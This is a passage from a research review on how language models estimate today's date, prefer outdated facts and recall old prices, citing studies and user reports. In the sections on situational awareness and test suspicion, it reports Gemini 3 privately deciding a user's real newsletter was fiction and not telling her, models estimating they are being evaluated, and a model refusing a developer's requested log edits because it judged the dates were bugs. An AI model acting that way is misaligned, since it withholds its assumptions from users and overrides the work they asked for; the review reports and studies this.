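These averages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because most of the 351 targets are years that no operator would enter. A model that rejects 1900 or 2250 might accept 2026. The test also covers only a single word after a year, so it is unclear how much the verb results matter to someone asking for a share price. The study does show that a model can answer "What year is it?" correctly while the rest of its output doesn't match that year. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether putting a date in the prompt changes the facts a model gives.

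### What a model without a date should infer

A model with no date in its input can still do better than repeat its cutoff year. The date of any question is the sum of three parts:

today = training cutoff + gap until release + time since release.

The model can estimate both the gap between its training cutoff and its release and the time since release. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) gives dates that imply a gap of about five months for GPT-5.5 and 16 months for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Other lists disagree about both models, so these figures serve only as a short and a long example. If people use a model evenly for one year after its release, the average question comes six months after release. Adding the gap puts the average question about 11 months after the cutoff in the short example and 22 months in the long one.

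Individual questions are spread over a one-year span around these averages, from five to 17 months after the cutoff with the short gap and from 16 to 28 months with the long one. The best guess for the calendar year also depends on the month of the cutoff. The table assumes that cutoffs fall equally often at the end of each month.

| Year the model names | Right with a 5-month gap | Right with a 16-month gap |
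|---|---|---|
| The cutoff year | 15% | 0% |
| One year later | 75% | 19% |
| Two years later | 10% | 74% |

A model's training cutoff year is a poor guess for the current year, whether the gap between the cutoff and the model's use is short or long. When the gap is long, the guess is always wrong because every question arrives in a later year. OLMo2 made this mistake when it answered 2023.

These averages depend on the assumption that people use a model evenly for a year. If they used it evenly for two years, the averages would rise to 17 and 28 months. If a successor replaced it after six months, they would fall to 8 and 19. Some models stay around much longer. Anthropic's list of training cutoffs still included Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, after the company had released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anyone using Opus 3 that month would have been using it nearly three years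 after its cutoff.

A larger problem is that the model has to count forward from its own training cutoff, and models often place that cutoff too early. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Opus 3 gave its cutoff as 2021. Adding 11 months to the end of 2021 gives November 2022, more than a year before the model's release in March 2024. A developer could avoid this by including the cutoff in the fine-tuning examples, with an instruction to assume that at least a year has passed.

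The estimate also affects how a model should treat dates in the conversation. A model in normal use should expect to receive log files from a year after its cutoff, but one that assumes today is its cutoff date will treat such a file as an error. It will also have no reason to think that a share price from around the cutoff is old. A model that estimates 11 or 22 months have passed has a reason to warn that the price may be old, even if it can't give the exact date.

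### Can models tell that they are in use?

This reasoning depends on the model accounting for the fact that its training is over and a user is now asking it something. Researchers treat this as part of *situational awareness*, which covers both the information a model has about itself and its circumstances and its ability to act on that information.

The best-known early test is the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024). It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories of tasks (*Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, 2025). Models have to report facts about their training and deployment, recognize text they generated, and follow instructions that depend on such facts (*The Self-Execution Benchmark*, 2025). GPT-4o scored 0.47 overall, and 0.50 when a prompt described its situation (*Looking Inward*, 2024).

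These overall scores do not measure how well a model can estimate the date. One part of the dataset comes closer, because models must distinguish prompts written for tests from prompts by real users. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a request for a lecture about the Critical Path Method, a project-planning technique. A model can recognize this as an ordinary request without accounting for the months since its training.

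An experiment in an appendix to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) tested whether a model could recognize that a news article was too recent to have been in its pre-training data. The model cited its cutoff of September 2021 and argued that later articles could not have been included. That is the right kind of reasoning, but the paper acknowledges that OpenAI may have supplied the cutoff through a hidden prompt or fine-tuning.

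The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicting. Models may recognize a published test because they have seen it in training, or repeat phrases about themselves that developers taught them. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset also rise with scores on general knowledge tests, so it isn't clear what the dataset measures.

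*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tests whether a model calls an available clock when a user returns to a conversation after a break that can last months. When the user's message contained no date, four setups with models that write out their reasoning called the clock in a combined 157 of 168 responses. A fifth setup, using qwen3-vl-plus, called it in one of 42. In a separate test that supplied the dates, qwen3-vl-plus made no errors on intervals or future dates but recognized only one of 14 past dates as past.

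The four successful setups evidently detected that the date was missing, which is more useful than guessing it when a clock is available. But a model that has the time may still not use it properly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether models account for elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool during a long conversation. According to the summary in *AgentTime* (2026), models often failed to allow for the age of their information even when each message had a timestamp.

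A post on the forum LessWrong, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, describes a simpler failure. Most people would take the question in the title to mean last December. GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" with a probability close to 100 percent, and also answered that mammoths were still alive in December. The author saw the same tendency in Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but ran few systematic tests. The models seem to pick the period that best matches the other words in the question. A question about whether a share price fell "in December" might therefore lead to a figure from the wrong year.

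### Wrong dates in products

In May 2025, people who asked Google whether it was 2025 got the reply "No, it is not 2025". The reply came from AI Overviews, the part of Google's search engine that generates summaries above the results. Futurism's *What Year Is It?* (2025) credits Wired with reporting the error. According to Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025), the summary also gave the year as 2024.

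Google corrected the answer within days. It also stopped hiding the notice that the summaries may contain mistakes, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025). A reporter who tried the question for TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) usually, but not always, got the right year. The correct replies began "Yes, according to the provided information", which the reporter took as a sign of a manual fix. The phrase would also make sense if Google had started inserting the date into the model's input. Google did not explain the cause, according to Neowin's *Google AI Overview finally admits that it's the year 2025* (2025).

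In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user was working on a script with Gemini when the model described the 2025 dates in the script's output as "far in the future" and attributed them to an error in the clock on the user's machine. When the user told it that today was April 3, 2025, it still replied that its "internal system clock" showed April 3, 2024.

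A language model has no clock. This one probably took the day and month from the conversation and the year from its weights. The model's written reasoning, which the user also posted, lists four explanations for the disagreement, starting with a typing error by the user, which is marked as the most likely. The list omits the simplest explanation, that a year had passed since the model's training data was written.

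Others in the thread reported getting dates in May 2024. One found that Gemini's web app gave the correct date while AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, did not. Another user explained that the app gives the model tools for looking things up, while AI Studio provides them only if the developer turns them on. That could explain the difference, though a third user insisted that AI Studio had given the right date a few days earlier.

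The same complaint was still appearing in January 2026. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, raoul (2026) describes showing a model a picture of a log with dates from that year. The model treated the dates as a bug and tried to fix them, and would not make the changes the developer had requested. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model that would not accept that it was 2025 and kept accusing him of a trick. These are individual complaints, so they illustrate the failure but don't show how often it happens.

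A wrong date can also cause errors in calculations without appearing in the reply. In the forum thread *Gemini's time question*, a developer describes asking Gemini 1.5 for the ages of some actors. The ages were a year too low, apparently because the model had used its cutoff of November 2023 as the present. It could have made this error even with the correct birth dates. The model accepted a different date when the developer supplied one.

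Errors last longer when an assistant writes them into files. In *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents* (2025), a user of the programming tool Cursor reported asking it in October 2025 to add the current date to some documents. Cursor wrote January 27, 2025 instead of October 7. The wrong date went into several files, including a changelog and web pages, and the user noticed it only when checking them by hand. A reply in the thread recommended telling the model to get the date from the computer's command line, which Cursor can use.

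## What changes when the model is given the date or recent evidence

If Cursor had read the date from the computer's clock, it would have put the right date in the changelog. But having the date doesn't necessarily improve the rest of a model's output. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a year in the system prompt, models often stated that year but rarely used verb tenses that matched it. Other experiments showed that a model can have both an old and a new version of a fact in its weights and still give the old one after it has been told the date.

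### One reform and thousands of changed answers

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its number of provinces from 63 to 34 by merging 52 of them into 23. It also abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards, the smallest units, with 3,321 larger ones. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses the reform to test whether language models that know about a change also apply it. The reform suits this test because it took effect on a single day and official tables give the correct answer for every old address.

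A typical question asks which province Hòa Hiệp commune is in, and gives its old district, Xuyên Mộc, and its old province, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. Since the reform, the answer has been Ho Chi Minh City, which absorbed that province. The researchers asked each question in three versions:

- a plain version that doesn't mention time
- a dated version that begins "As of" and a month after the reform
- a version that begins by mentioning the 2025 reorganization

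The rest of the wording is identical, including a request to reply with the name only.

The basic set has 80 wards whose province merged into one with a different name, and 40 whose province kept its name. The 40 are controls, because their correct answer is the same before and after the reform. If the opening words change a model's answers about the controls, those words are making it guess at mergers that never happened.

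A program sorts the answers by the provinces they name. An answer is correct if it names only the new province and *old-only* if it names only the old one. Some answers name both or neither. Phan and Nguyen pay special attention to old-only answers because the user gets no sign that they are outdated. To check the program, both researchers labeled 200 answers without seeing its labels. Their labels matched the program's on 93 and 92 percent of the answers. Most disagreements were about answers that named both provinces.

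The researchers also separated models that lack information about the reform from models that have it but don't apply it. They counted a model as having the information if it gave the new province for at least half of the 80 wards when the question mentioned the reorganization. Of 67 models, 20 passed. The researchers excluded three others for returning too many empty answers, but two of those would otherwise have passed, so 20 is a minimum. Of the 26 models the researchers ran on their own machines, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B passed.

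### The old map as the default

Fourteen of the 20 models that knew the reform named only the new province for at most 11 percent of the plain questions. The best results were 55 percent for Muse-Glimmer, 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Muse-Glimmer had an advantage because its chat template had already supplied the date.

Phan and Nguyen call this behavior the *temporal default*. A model that knows both an older and a newer state of the world answers from the older one unless the question is tied to a date. Adding a date to the questions often overcame this. Six models gave the new province for all the wards when the question was dated, and eight did when it mentioned the reform. Four weaker models needed the mention of the reform. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, was right on 20 percent of the dated questions and 78 percent of those that mentioned the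 reform.

Some answers that scored low were still useful. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone for only 2 percent of the plain questions, but 86 percent of its answers mentioned it, usually by giving the old province and adding that it had changed. This is much better for the user than getting only the old province, but an app that reads only the first name in the reply would still record the wrong one.

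The controls suggest that most of these gains come from knowledge. For GPT-6 and most of the Claude models that passed the knowledge test, neither opening phrase changed the answers about unaffected provinces by more than three percentage points. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, however, placed some wards from these provinces in a neighboring province when the question mentioned a date or the reform, and their accuracy fell by 18 to 21 points. Mentioning the reform can also help a model guess. MiniMax-M3, which failed the knowledge test, rose from 0 to 43 percent, perhaps by naming a plausible merger partner. The researchers therefore treat the effect of the date as the better estimate of the default's strength.

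The models may also give old answers because a question that mentions an abolished district can be read as a question about the old map. To check this, the researchers asked about wards by their new names, without a district, using 120 names that had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82 percent of them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 almost never did. For those two models, the old address in the question seems to cause much of the problem, while DeepSeek usually answers from the old map even without one.

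Ordinary wording in a question may also help. When questions in Vietnamese began with the word for "currently", Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in at least 92 percent of their answers. This worked as well as including a date. People who ask for a live figure often say "now" or "today", which may make these models less likely to choose the older of two prices they know.

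### The same date in different places

Operators usually put the date in the system prompt, where it applies to the whole conversation. Phan and Nguyen compared this with putting it in the question. They used the 80 wards again but left the old province out of the question so that a model couldn't copy it. They also compared models with *reasoning* (writing out intermediate steps before answering) on and off. The table shows how often the answers were old-only.

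| Date the model receives | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| "Today is" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models; 19% and 31% for the other two | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of" at the start of the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

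With reasoning off, most models still gave answers based on the old map when the system prompt included today's date. Putting the date in the question worked better, and with reasoning on, it almost eliminated answers that gave only the old province. Some models did well even with the date in the system prompt. With reasoning on, Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 90 percent of its answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave both provinces but put the old one first in 96 percent.

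Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt tells the model what the present is, while a date in the question tells it which period the question is about. When they moved the "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question, six of eight models gave fewer old-only answers. Rewording it as an "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra slightly worse. These results fit the suggestion, but Phan and Nguyen did not examine what happens inside the models.

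Reasoning seems to make a model better at using a date in the question, but it doesn't reliably lead the model to check whether its facts have changed. When the question had a date, reasoning raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score from 20 to 94 percent. On the plain questions that included the old province, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the new province alone 51 percent of the time without reasoning and only 9 percent with it. It often named both, with the old one first.

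A date tool helped even less than the system prompt. The researchers gave six models a function that returns the current date but did not tell them to use it. With reasoning off, five never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29 percent of the questions and gave the old province every time. When the researchers placed the tool's result in the conversation themselves, or gave the date in an earlier message, between 69 and 99 percent of the answers were still old-only. GPT-6-Luna mostly used the date when reasoning was on and it was told to call the tool, though 29 percent of its answers were old-only.

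The researchers also told DeepSeek the date and had it rewrite each question before a second model answered it. This reduced answers that gave only the old information for all six answering models, but DeepSeek inserted the old province as a fact into seven of the 80 questions, and accuracy on the control wards fell by 8 to 12 points. Adding "as of" and the date to the question worked better and doesn't require a second model, but an operator who does this should still check questions whose answers haven't changed.

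The researchers designed all the date-placement tests after seeing the main results, so these tests are exploratory. They chose the test for knowledge of the reform beforehand. Most figures come from a single run, and repeated runs of four models varied by up to 10 points. The 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces, and wards from the same province share an answer, so they provide less evidence than 80 independent questions would. The researchers calculate that a result of zero old-only answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent.

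The study covers one reform in one language, with questions generated from templates, so the percentages may be very different for office holders or share prices. Still, the difference between 68 to 100 percent and zero is too large for a few unusual wards to explain. "As of" also reduced old-only answers in a larger test with 300 wards from all 29 provinces that had disappeared.

### When the older fact scores higher

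*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker version of the temporal default in base models, which suggests that the default does not come only from training chat models to answer in a certain style. The study covers 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024, including heads of state, company chief executives and sports coaches. For each change, it compares the probabilities that a model gives to the old and new holders' names.

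A model shows what they call *parametric temporal conflict* when it prefers the old name for a plain question q but strongly prefers the new name once the question has a date:

P(old name | q) > P(new name | q),

P(new name | q with date) ≫ P(old name | q with date).

To exclude cases where the model had never learned the new name, the researchers required the name to have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token in the dated question, which corresponds to about 5 percent per token. This threshold is fairly lenient, so some of the names that passed may be plausible guesses. The order of the four models stayed the same when the researchers made the threshold stricter or looser.

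Next, they tried two ways of getting the model to give the new name. One put a date before the plain question, and the other told the model to answer with the "current, most up-to-date fact". The table gives the share of eligible cases with a conflict and how often each method resolved it.

| Model | Cases with a conflict | Resolved by a date | Resolved by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
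| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The date's advantage comes partly from how cases were selected, since a case counted as a conflict only if a dated question had already produced the new name. The instruction's weak effect is more informative. A general request for current information doesn't specify which year is current, and these base models had no other source for it. The Claude models in the Vietnamese test responded much better to "currently", perhaps because they had more training in following instructions.

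The researchers also copied internal numbers from a model's run on the dated question into its run on the plain one, much as van Adrichem and colleagues had done with verb tense. At the best layer, this switched the preference to the new name in 72 to 85 percent of the conflicts. Adding the same combination of changes to the numbers for every question about a given type of office worked in 29 to 62 percent, while a random combination of the same size worked in 18 to 31 percent. The new name was evidently available inside the model even without the date. The success of the random changes also suggests that many of the preferences for the old name were slight.

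Conflicts were much rarer here than in the Vietnamese test. One likely reason is that many of the changes of office were years old by the time the models were trained, whereas Vietnam's reform came close to the end of their training data. Decades of documents describe the old provinces, and only a few months' worth describe the new ones. For the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, and only Llama, which has the latest training data, still had many for 2022 to 2024. This pattern is consistent with conflicts depending on how much text there is about each fact, but Hossain and colleagues did not count the documents.

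The two studies also measure different things. Hossain and colleagues compared only two names, and when they let the base models write freely, the models often produced a definition or other text with no name in it, so their percentages don't measure how often users would get an outdated answer. Their classifier, trained on the models' internal numbers, predicted the conflicts little better than chance, so software can't yet use this method to add a date only to the questions that need one.

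For a share price, the model rarely has just two values to choose between, because its weights may reflect hundreds of old prices. Neither study tested prices, but if the same default applies, the model will tend to give a price from well before its cutoff, even when it has some information about a later price.

### Dates that the user does not see

A developer may think that a model has no date when it has one. *The Date You Didn't Set* found that Llama's template inserts one automatically. Published templates state the date very briefly. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces Llama's wording, which is "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" followed by "Today Date: 23 July 2024". The template doesn't state that seven months of events are missing or that prices may have changed. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Haiku 3 did include instructions for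 allowing for the gap.

Companies that host models may also add a date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3 for the date through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. They left the system prompt empty and gave the model no tools or internet access, and Qwen3's own template contains no date. Qwen3 still gave the date as July 10, 2026, and its reply attributed this to the context it had been given. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also had the date without the researchers supplying it.

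A model may receive the date even in tests meant to run without one. Phan and Nguyen found that GPT-5.5 already had the date through the reseller they used, so its plain questions weren't undated. It still gave only the old province every time. They did not check the other access routes for hidden dates, so some of the other models may have had one too. If so, a background date does even less to overcome the models' default to outdated answers than their comparison suggests.

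Muse-Glimmer's answers depended largely on two lines in its usual template, which state the training cutoff and today's date. With those lines, it named only the new province for 55 percent of the plain questions. When Phan and Nguyen removed them, this fell to 9 percent, and 89 percent of the answers named only the old province. When they instead changed the date to one before the reform, 99 percent named only the old province. Most of the other models' answers barely changed when the system prompt included the same information, perhaps because their developers had not trained them with it.

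A hidden date also affects questions that have nothing to do with time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models standard tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and translation. They repeated each test with every date in 2024, changing nothing else. A model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming and 14 on mathematics.

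These gaps overstate the effect of a typical change of date because each one compares the two most extreme results from a whole year. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the general knowledge test, the best and worst dates were 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation was about half a point. No dates were consistently better, and a date that raised one model's score was about as likely to lower another's. Rewording the system prompt had a similar effect.

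The date seems to change answers the model was already unsure of. The same Llama model gave an average probability of 84 percent to answers that stayed the same all year, and 42 percent to those that changed with the date. A model may be similarly unsure of a price, so someone who asks for it on two different days could get two different figures and mistake the difference for a market movement. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not include questions like this, but the same mechanism would apply.

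### Setting the date back

Researchers who test forecasting want a model to answer as if it were an earlier year, without recalling the outcome. The easiest way to test predictions of share prices from 2015 would be to tell the model that its knowledge ends in 2014.

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such instructions on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. They used three kinds of questions:

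- Questions about changed facts, such as who is president of the United States when the stated cutoff is 2022. The models switched to the earlier answer in about 82.5 percent of cases.
- Questions about words with new meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70 percent.
- Questions about the consequences of a later event. A model with a cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. The success rate was only about 19 percent.

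The models could follow the instruction when the question was directly about the changed fact, but they rarely worked out what else would be different. Reasoning helped with questions about these consequences. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded on about 70 percent of them, and OpenAI's o3 on about half. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains, again mainly on these questions, from prompts that make the model recall relevant knowledge before it answers.

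A similar weakness may appear when a model is given a later date. A model told that it is 2026 may give the right year when asked but fail to work out that a salary, a tax threshold or an exchange rate from its training data has probably changed. The Vietnamese results seem to fit this pattern, but they are not fully comparable with Gao and colleagues' results, because the Vietnamese test requires the model to use something it knows rather than leave it out. Phan and Nguyen also tried an earlier date and got old answers from every model. Most of these models had given old answers without any date, however, so this is little evidence of whether models handle earlier or later dates more easily.

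### Recent documents alongside old ones

A document can supply a fact that is missing from a model's weights. Phan and Nguyen gave models short passages about the new provinces, taken from Wikipedia or generated from the official tables. Seven small models that lacked information about the reform answered about a third of the questions correctly without the passages and 71 to 98 percent with them.

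Real searches often return old pages along with new ones. When the researchers added a passage from before the reform, 14 to 30 percent of the small models' answers were outdated, compared with 2 to 19 percent with the new passage alone. Labeling each passage with its date gave the models enough information to choose the newer one, but it reduced the share of outdated answers by at most four percentage points.

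The form of the passages mattered too. In one set of 220 questions, the new information came from a Wikipedia excerpt and the old information from a short generated passage. The small models gave outdated answers to 32 to 62 percent of the questions. They may have preferred the generated passage because it was easier to use, since it states the answer plainly and the reader doesn't have to search for it as in the excerpt. Even when the models were given only the new excerpt, up to 34 percent of their answers were outdated.

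Five models that already knew about the reform did much better, with outdated answers in 0 to 5 percent of cases when both passages came from the same type of source. Knowing about the change may help a model recognize the current passage, but these models are also mostly larger or from other companies, so the comparison can't show that their knowledge made the difference. For most questions the new passage was generated and cleaner than a typical web page, so real search results would probably cause more errors.

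### Chatbots that knew the year but not the next one

In January 2026, several chatbots gave the current year correctly but got the following year wrong. Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, asked Google's AI Overviews whether 2027 was next year. The feature answered no, giving the current year as 2026, next year as 2028, and the year after that as 2027. In another attempt, it gave the current year as 2025. Posts on Reddit suggested that the error had lasted for more than a week.

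The free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-5.2, also began with "No" but corrected itself within the same reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same after giving the full date, January 15, 2026. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

The word order in these replies suggests an explanation. In each wrong reply, the model wrote "No" before it wrote the current year. "No" would be a likely start because 2027 was more than a year away when most of its training documents were written. Once the reply contained "2026", the correct answer became much more probable. This fits the corrections by ChatGPT and Claude, and would make the error another case in which a background date did not override an old default. The explanation doesn't cover why AI Overviews went on to put 2028 before 2027, and nobody has published a test of it.

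The same thing could happen with a price. If a reply gives the figure before mentioning the date, the date comes too late to affect the figure. Reasoning before the answer lets the model consider the date first, which may be why it helped so much with dated questions in the Vietnamese test.

### Evidence that a model explains away

Some models have rejected the date itself. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review from November 2025, reprints Andrej Karpathy's account of his argument with Gemini 3 over whether the year was 2025. He had access to the model a day before its release on November 18, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. It replied that he had faked them with generative AI, and pointed to small details in the thumbnails as proof.

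Karpathy then noticed that he had not turned on the model's Google Search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and accepted the date. The information was much the same, but it now came from a tool instead of the user. Treating the two differently is somewhat reasonable, because some users paste false material into conversations. Chatbots that denied the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made a similar error about a single news event.

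Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt gave an older date, the model was relying on its operator's information over its user's, and a correct prompt might have prevented the argument. His account doesn't include the prompt, so we can't tell whether the date came from the prompt or the weights.

Recent evidence can also change a model's account of the situation without correcting the date it assumes. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes sharing a security camera picture, which the model flagged as having the wrong year. The user played along and eventually got the model to describe the picture as coming from the future. Its replies then treated the conversation as taking place in April 2024 with someone sending information back from 2025.

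### Does an unexpected date suggest a test or a fiction?

Gemini 3 sometimes treated the date as unreal even when its system prompt gave it correctly. The same review quotes Alice Blair, who asked the model to edit an issue of her nonfiction newsletter about AI. The prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its written reasoning, the model called the newsletter a "purely fictional scenario", partly because of that date and partly because it did not recognize GPT-5 as a real model. It returned the edits without telling her this.

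*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes similar reasoning three months later, when the model had search results. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model found news from 2026 about a second Trump term and labeled it "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it concluded that the search results were simulated and that someone was testing how it handled future scenarios. It cited the date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence. Asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered writing a forecast in the style of news.

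According to the post, the final answers were nearly always reasonable, and the answer about the Department of War was correct. The suspicion mostly added time and text, though that may not hold for every task. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's programming tool describes asking for help moving a website to another format. The model offered to add links supporting some statements about a war, but none of the links worked. It then gave reasons for treating 2026 as the future. When asked for the same kind of links, the Gemini app found several current ones.

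In these transcripts, a model writes that the date makes a test more likely. Nobody repeated the same requests with a different date, so the transcripts don't establish that the date caused the suspicion. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what determines a model's answer. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 too heavily on tests, which would make it suspicious of many things besides dates. She reports that during a casual programming task, it estimated a 10 to 65 percent chance that it was being evaluated. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposes that the suspicion is a side effect of training the model to resist manipulation by text in web pages.

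A correct date might also look false for a simpler reason. During training, a model sees almost no genuine documents from after its cutoff, and most of the text that mentions later years is forecasts, plans and fiction. A system prompt dated the following year resembles that text if the model doesn't allow for the time since its training. The reasoning quoted in both posts is consistent with this, as the model kept proposing predictions and fictional settings as explanations. A developer could test the idea by adding training examples in which ordinary users ask ordinary questions after the cutoff.

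To measure how often a date makes a model suspect a test or a fiction, researchers would need to send the same request with several dates, some before the cutoff and some well after it, and count how often the model's reasoning mentions either. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did part of this by using several dates, all after the stated cutoff of Llama 3.1. They found that accuracy did not generally decline as the date moved further into 2024, but they did not check whether the models expressed suspicion. Phan and Nguyen recorded which province each model named, so their scores can't distinguish a model that applied the new map from one that merely played along with the date.

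## Where the price, temperature or score comes from

When a model accepts today's date but has no live data, the number in its answer has to come from its weights. The model may recall a price from its training documents, blend several prices into one that appears in none of them, or produce a number that is typical of such answers. Experiments show that models recall many old values, and some results suggest that they also fall back on typical ones. Blending is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

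### Old values in the weights

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for economic figures on specific dates, such as the closing level of the S&P 500 share index. They set the model to choose the most probable token every time. In the basic test, the prompt contained only the question and instructions for formatting the answer.

For dates between January 1990 and September 2023, just before the model's stated cutoff, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the US unemployment rate and 0.15 points for GDP growth. For some dates, it gave the exact level of the S&P 500. It recalled the prices of individual shares better when the company was prominent and the date was recent.

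Both patterns make sense if a model learns best what its training documents repeat most. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) notes that memorization increases with repetition, and newspapers and websites repeat the price of a famous share far more often than that of an obscure one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found better recall of recent dates when comparing the last ten years with a period going back to 1990, so their result is consistent with thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff.

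Newer models also recall financial data. *MemTrial* (2026) gave models only a date and asked for the returns of several classes of investment. Their answers tracked the real returns for dates before each model's cutoff, but hardly at all for later dates. *Profit Mirage* (2025) used 2,000 questions about January 2022 to June 2023, including Nvidia's closing price on a given day. The models scored 90 percent on questions about price trends and did best on how a share had reacted to a major event. A model may therefore recall that a share rose sharply but not its exact price.

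*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested whether models could predict how a share would move around an earnings announcement. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the move for 59 percent of announcements from before its training cutoff and 53 percent of later ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 58 to 45 percent. A change in the markets could also cause such a drop, as *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out. But when the first paper hid the share's name and the dates, Gemini's average gain on announcements from before the cutoff fell from 0.33 percent to 0.01 percent per announcement, which suggests that it had been recalling outcomes.

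All these tests asked about a particular date or event. Someone who asks for Tencent's price "today" is asking about a day that none of the training documents describe. The tests show that old prices are available in the weights, but not which one the model will output. The temporal default would make an older one more likely.

### When there is nothing to recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about October 2023 to February 2025, a period after its training data ended. They asked for "a precise answer" and did not mention that it could decline. The average error rose from 0.03 to 0.26 percentage points for unemployment and from 0.15 to 0.95 points for GDP growth. For the monthly change in the number of US jobs, the average error reached 97 percent, compared with almost zero in the ten years before the cutoff.

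These differences probably have more to do with the quantities than with the model. US unemployment changed by only a few tenths of a point during those months, so repeating the last known rate would have given a similar error. The number of new jobs varies widely from month to month, so neither the last value nor a typical one is a good guess. The errors are consistent with both methods, so they can't show which one GPT-4o used.

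The model might also extend a trend. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) argues that models have to extrapolate after their cutoff because they have no values to recall. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, GPT-3 performed well at continuing series of numbers from after its cutoff, including the 2022 share price of the chipmaker TSMC. However, the prompt contained the earlier part of each series. A live question usually includes no earlier prices, so the model would first have to supply them from its weights.

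Models sometimes decline to answer instead of producing a number. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a figure for a particular company, such as its share price, had gone up or down on a given day or in a given quarter, without any hint of the outcome. The study added the probabilities of "up" and "down" to measure how likely the model was to give either answer. The total averaged 0.88 for questions about daily share moves in 2020. It stayed below 0.00001 for all 6,619 questions about quarters after the model's December 2023 cutoff, because the model declined to answer.

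The wording of the prompts may explain much of the difference between Llama and GPT-4o, since only Llama had an easy way to decline. An unfamiliar date is also easier to recognize than an undated question that requires information the model hasn't seen, so a question about the price "today" might produce more invented figures than the Llama result suggests.

### An early test of share prices

Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, asked models for the highest or lowest price of a share on a given day. They asked 560 questions, covering 70 shares and four days between May and August 2022. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two seven-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of them trained for chat. All are now obsolete, but the results still help explain where a wrong price comes from.

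GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined every question, which was sensible because both had a training cutoff of September 2021. Llama 2's training data did cover the period, and both versions usually answered. Kang and Liu measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's price and the real one, in either direction.

| Model and prompt | Mean absolute error | Whole-dollar part correct | Exactly correct |
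|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, question only | $6,357.60 | 2.0% | 0% |
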